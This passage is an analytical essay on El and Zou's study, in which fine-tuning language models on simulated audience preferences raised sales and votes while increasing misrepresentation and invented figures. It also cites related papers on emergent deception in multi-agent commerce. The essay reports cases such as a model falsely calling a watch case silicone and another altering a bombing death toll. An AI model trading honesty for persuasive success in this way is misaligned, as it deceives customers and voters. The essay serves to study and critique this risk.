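This method is called rejection fine-tuning. It fits no reward, and simply copies whatever the audience preferred. El and Zou also introduced a second method, text feedback, in which the model learns to predict the customers' comments as well:

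loss = − log P(winning pitch) − Σ log P(customer's comment)

The sum covers all 20 customers. The comments are meant to show which part of a pitch worked, because with only a choice, the whole pitch gets the credit or blame.

The competitors did not adapt to each other, and the customers never changed. During training, each pitch's rival was another draft by the same model for the same product, so the competition was only in the selection of winners.

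After training, El and Zou had the models compete with their untrained versions on new products, candidates and articles. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. These are the results with text feedback, where the last two columns give the percentage of messages with the problem:

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
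| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8 | 5.5 |

In the election task, populist language also became more common, rising from 26.7% to 29.9% of messages for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly more common too. One trained model advertised a watch case as made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

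El and Zou call this trade of honesty for success "Moloch's bargain". The evidence for harm is fairly consistent, but harm and success did not always rise together. Qwen misrepresented products more often with hardly any gain in sales, and Llama won more readers while inventing fewer figures. The abstract makes the link look tighter by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. The numbers in each pair come from different training methods, and those in the second pair also come from different models.

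Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 to 13 pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times, which measures how consistent the check is but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

The results also depend on what counts as harm. The disinformation check flagged only numbers that weren't in the source, so it would miss a false claim without a number. It is debatable whether populist language is harmful, but El and Zou argue that it oversimplifies issues and deepens divisions.

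### How far to trust a simulated audience

The 20 personalities came from a collection of character biographies that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Success rose by similar or larger amounts, but the harms changed considerably. The table gives the average relative change over both models and both training methods:

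| Problem | Characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Invented figures in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Invented figures on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | +22.1% | −5.7% |

Only the first two increases are similar enough across audiences to count as robust. El and Zou suggest that exaggerated marketing and populism appeal to nearly everyone, and that the appeal of the other tactics depends on details of worldview and experience that only the biographies contain.

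They also tested one trained model on people. Participants read pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training with text feedback and one after, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The p-value of 0.00016 overstates the certainty of this result, because the statistical test treats all 925 answers as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 pairs. More importantly, the experiment shows that people found the new descriptions more persuasive, but not that the false ones persuaded them. Under 3% of pitches contained misrepresentation, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary improvements in style.

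A simulated customer never receives the product, so it never finds out that the case isn't silicone. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the harm. All the simulated customers were the same language model, which may favour writing that resembles its own.

Two other papers are relevant to the explanation but do not repeat the experiment. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models traded with each other by email in a competitive simulated market. Nothing in the set-up was designed to elicit deception, yet 12.6% of 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Models sent such emails more often when their stock was low and after receiving one. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models tested chose harmful memes more often, by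 an average of 14.8 percentage points, when the prompt put them under economic pressure to survive. Competitive situations can therefore make models behave worse without any training on an audience's choices.

Training on a commercial goal doesn't always increase deception, either. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) trained a model towards business goals with 50 steps of reinforcement learning, and its rate of deception rose by 2 points, which was not statistically clear. That run was short, but so was El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, which took about 64 steps if each of the 1,024 products supplied one example. The type of training or the task may therefore matter more than the length of training.

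### Why the results differ

The redistribution rule served a group, but it had to beat a rival to get votes, just as the language models did, so competition alone does not explain the difference between them. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that training on pairwise preferences against another policy can be a constant-sum game, because the two chances of being preferred always add up to 1. In such a game, whether between redistribution rules or sales pitches, trying to win more often is the same as trying to get a bigger lead, as with the own-minus-partner's ranker in the prisoner's dilemma.

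The two cases give contestants very different ways to win. A redistribution rule wins votes by changing what people earn, and it can make a whole group better off by getting its members to contribute. A sales pitch competes with another pitch for the same product, and the simulated customer has to buy in response to one of them. The model can't improve the product or lower its price, so it can win the sale only through its wording.

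The judges also had different stakes. The voters in Koster and colleagues' study had earned money under both rules and were about to play again under one of them, so they would have voted against a rule that sounded fair but paid badly. The simulated customers lost nothing by believing a false claim.

This difference in stakes is a plausible explanation for the results, but the studies can't establish it because too much else differs:

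- The redistribution rule produces four shares that add up to 1, so it has no means of lying, while a language model can write anything.
- Koster and colleagues fitted their simulated players to recordings of people in the same game. El and Zou's audience was a general language model playing a part.
- The rule was a small network trained from scratch. The language models already knew how advertisers and politicians write.
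- El and Zou looked for several specific harms, while Koster and colleagues measured mainly votes, earnings and equality.

El and Zou's experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the audience's influence, such as training a model on a random choice between its two pitches. If misrepresentation rose just as much, the cause would be training on the model's own writing, not the customers' preferences.

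Two further experiments could test whether misrepresentation arises because evaluators have no stake in the outcome or because they judge by description. In one, simulated customers would learn what they had really bought and remember it the next time the same seller approached them. If misrepresentation then fell, that would support the first explanation. In the other, language models would write campaign speeches for redistribution rules, and people would vote on the rules before playing the game. False promises in the speeches would suggest that judging by description is the problem, even when voters have to live with the result.

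Even if voters had a stake, a majority could still vote to exploit a minority. In the redistribution game, the head could respond by refusing to contribute, but someone who can't withhold anything the majority needs lacks this protection. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train the next rule may try to influence it. For instance, a head could contribute nothing during data collection so that the next rule learns to offer heads more. The voting procedure doesn't prevent this, since it only removes the reason to misreport which of two existing rules one prefers.
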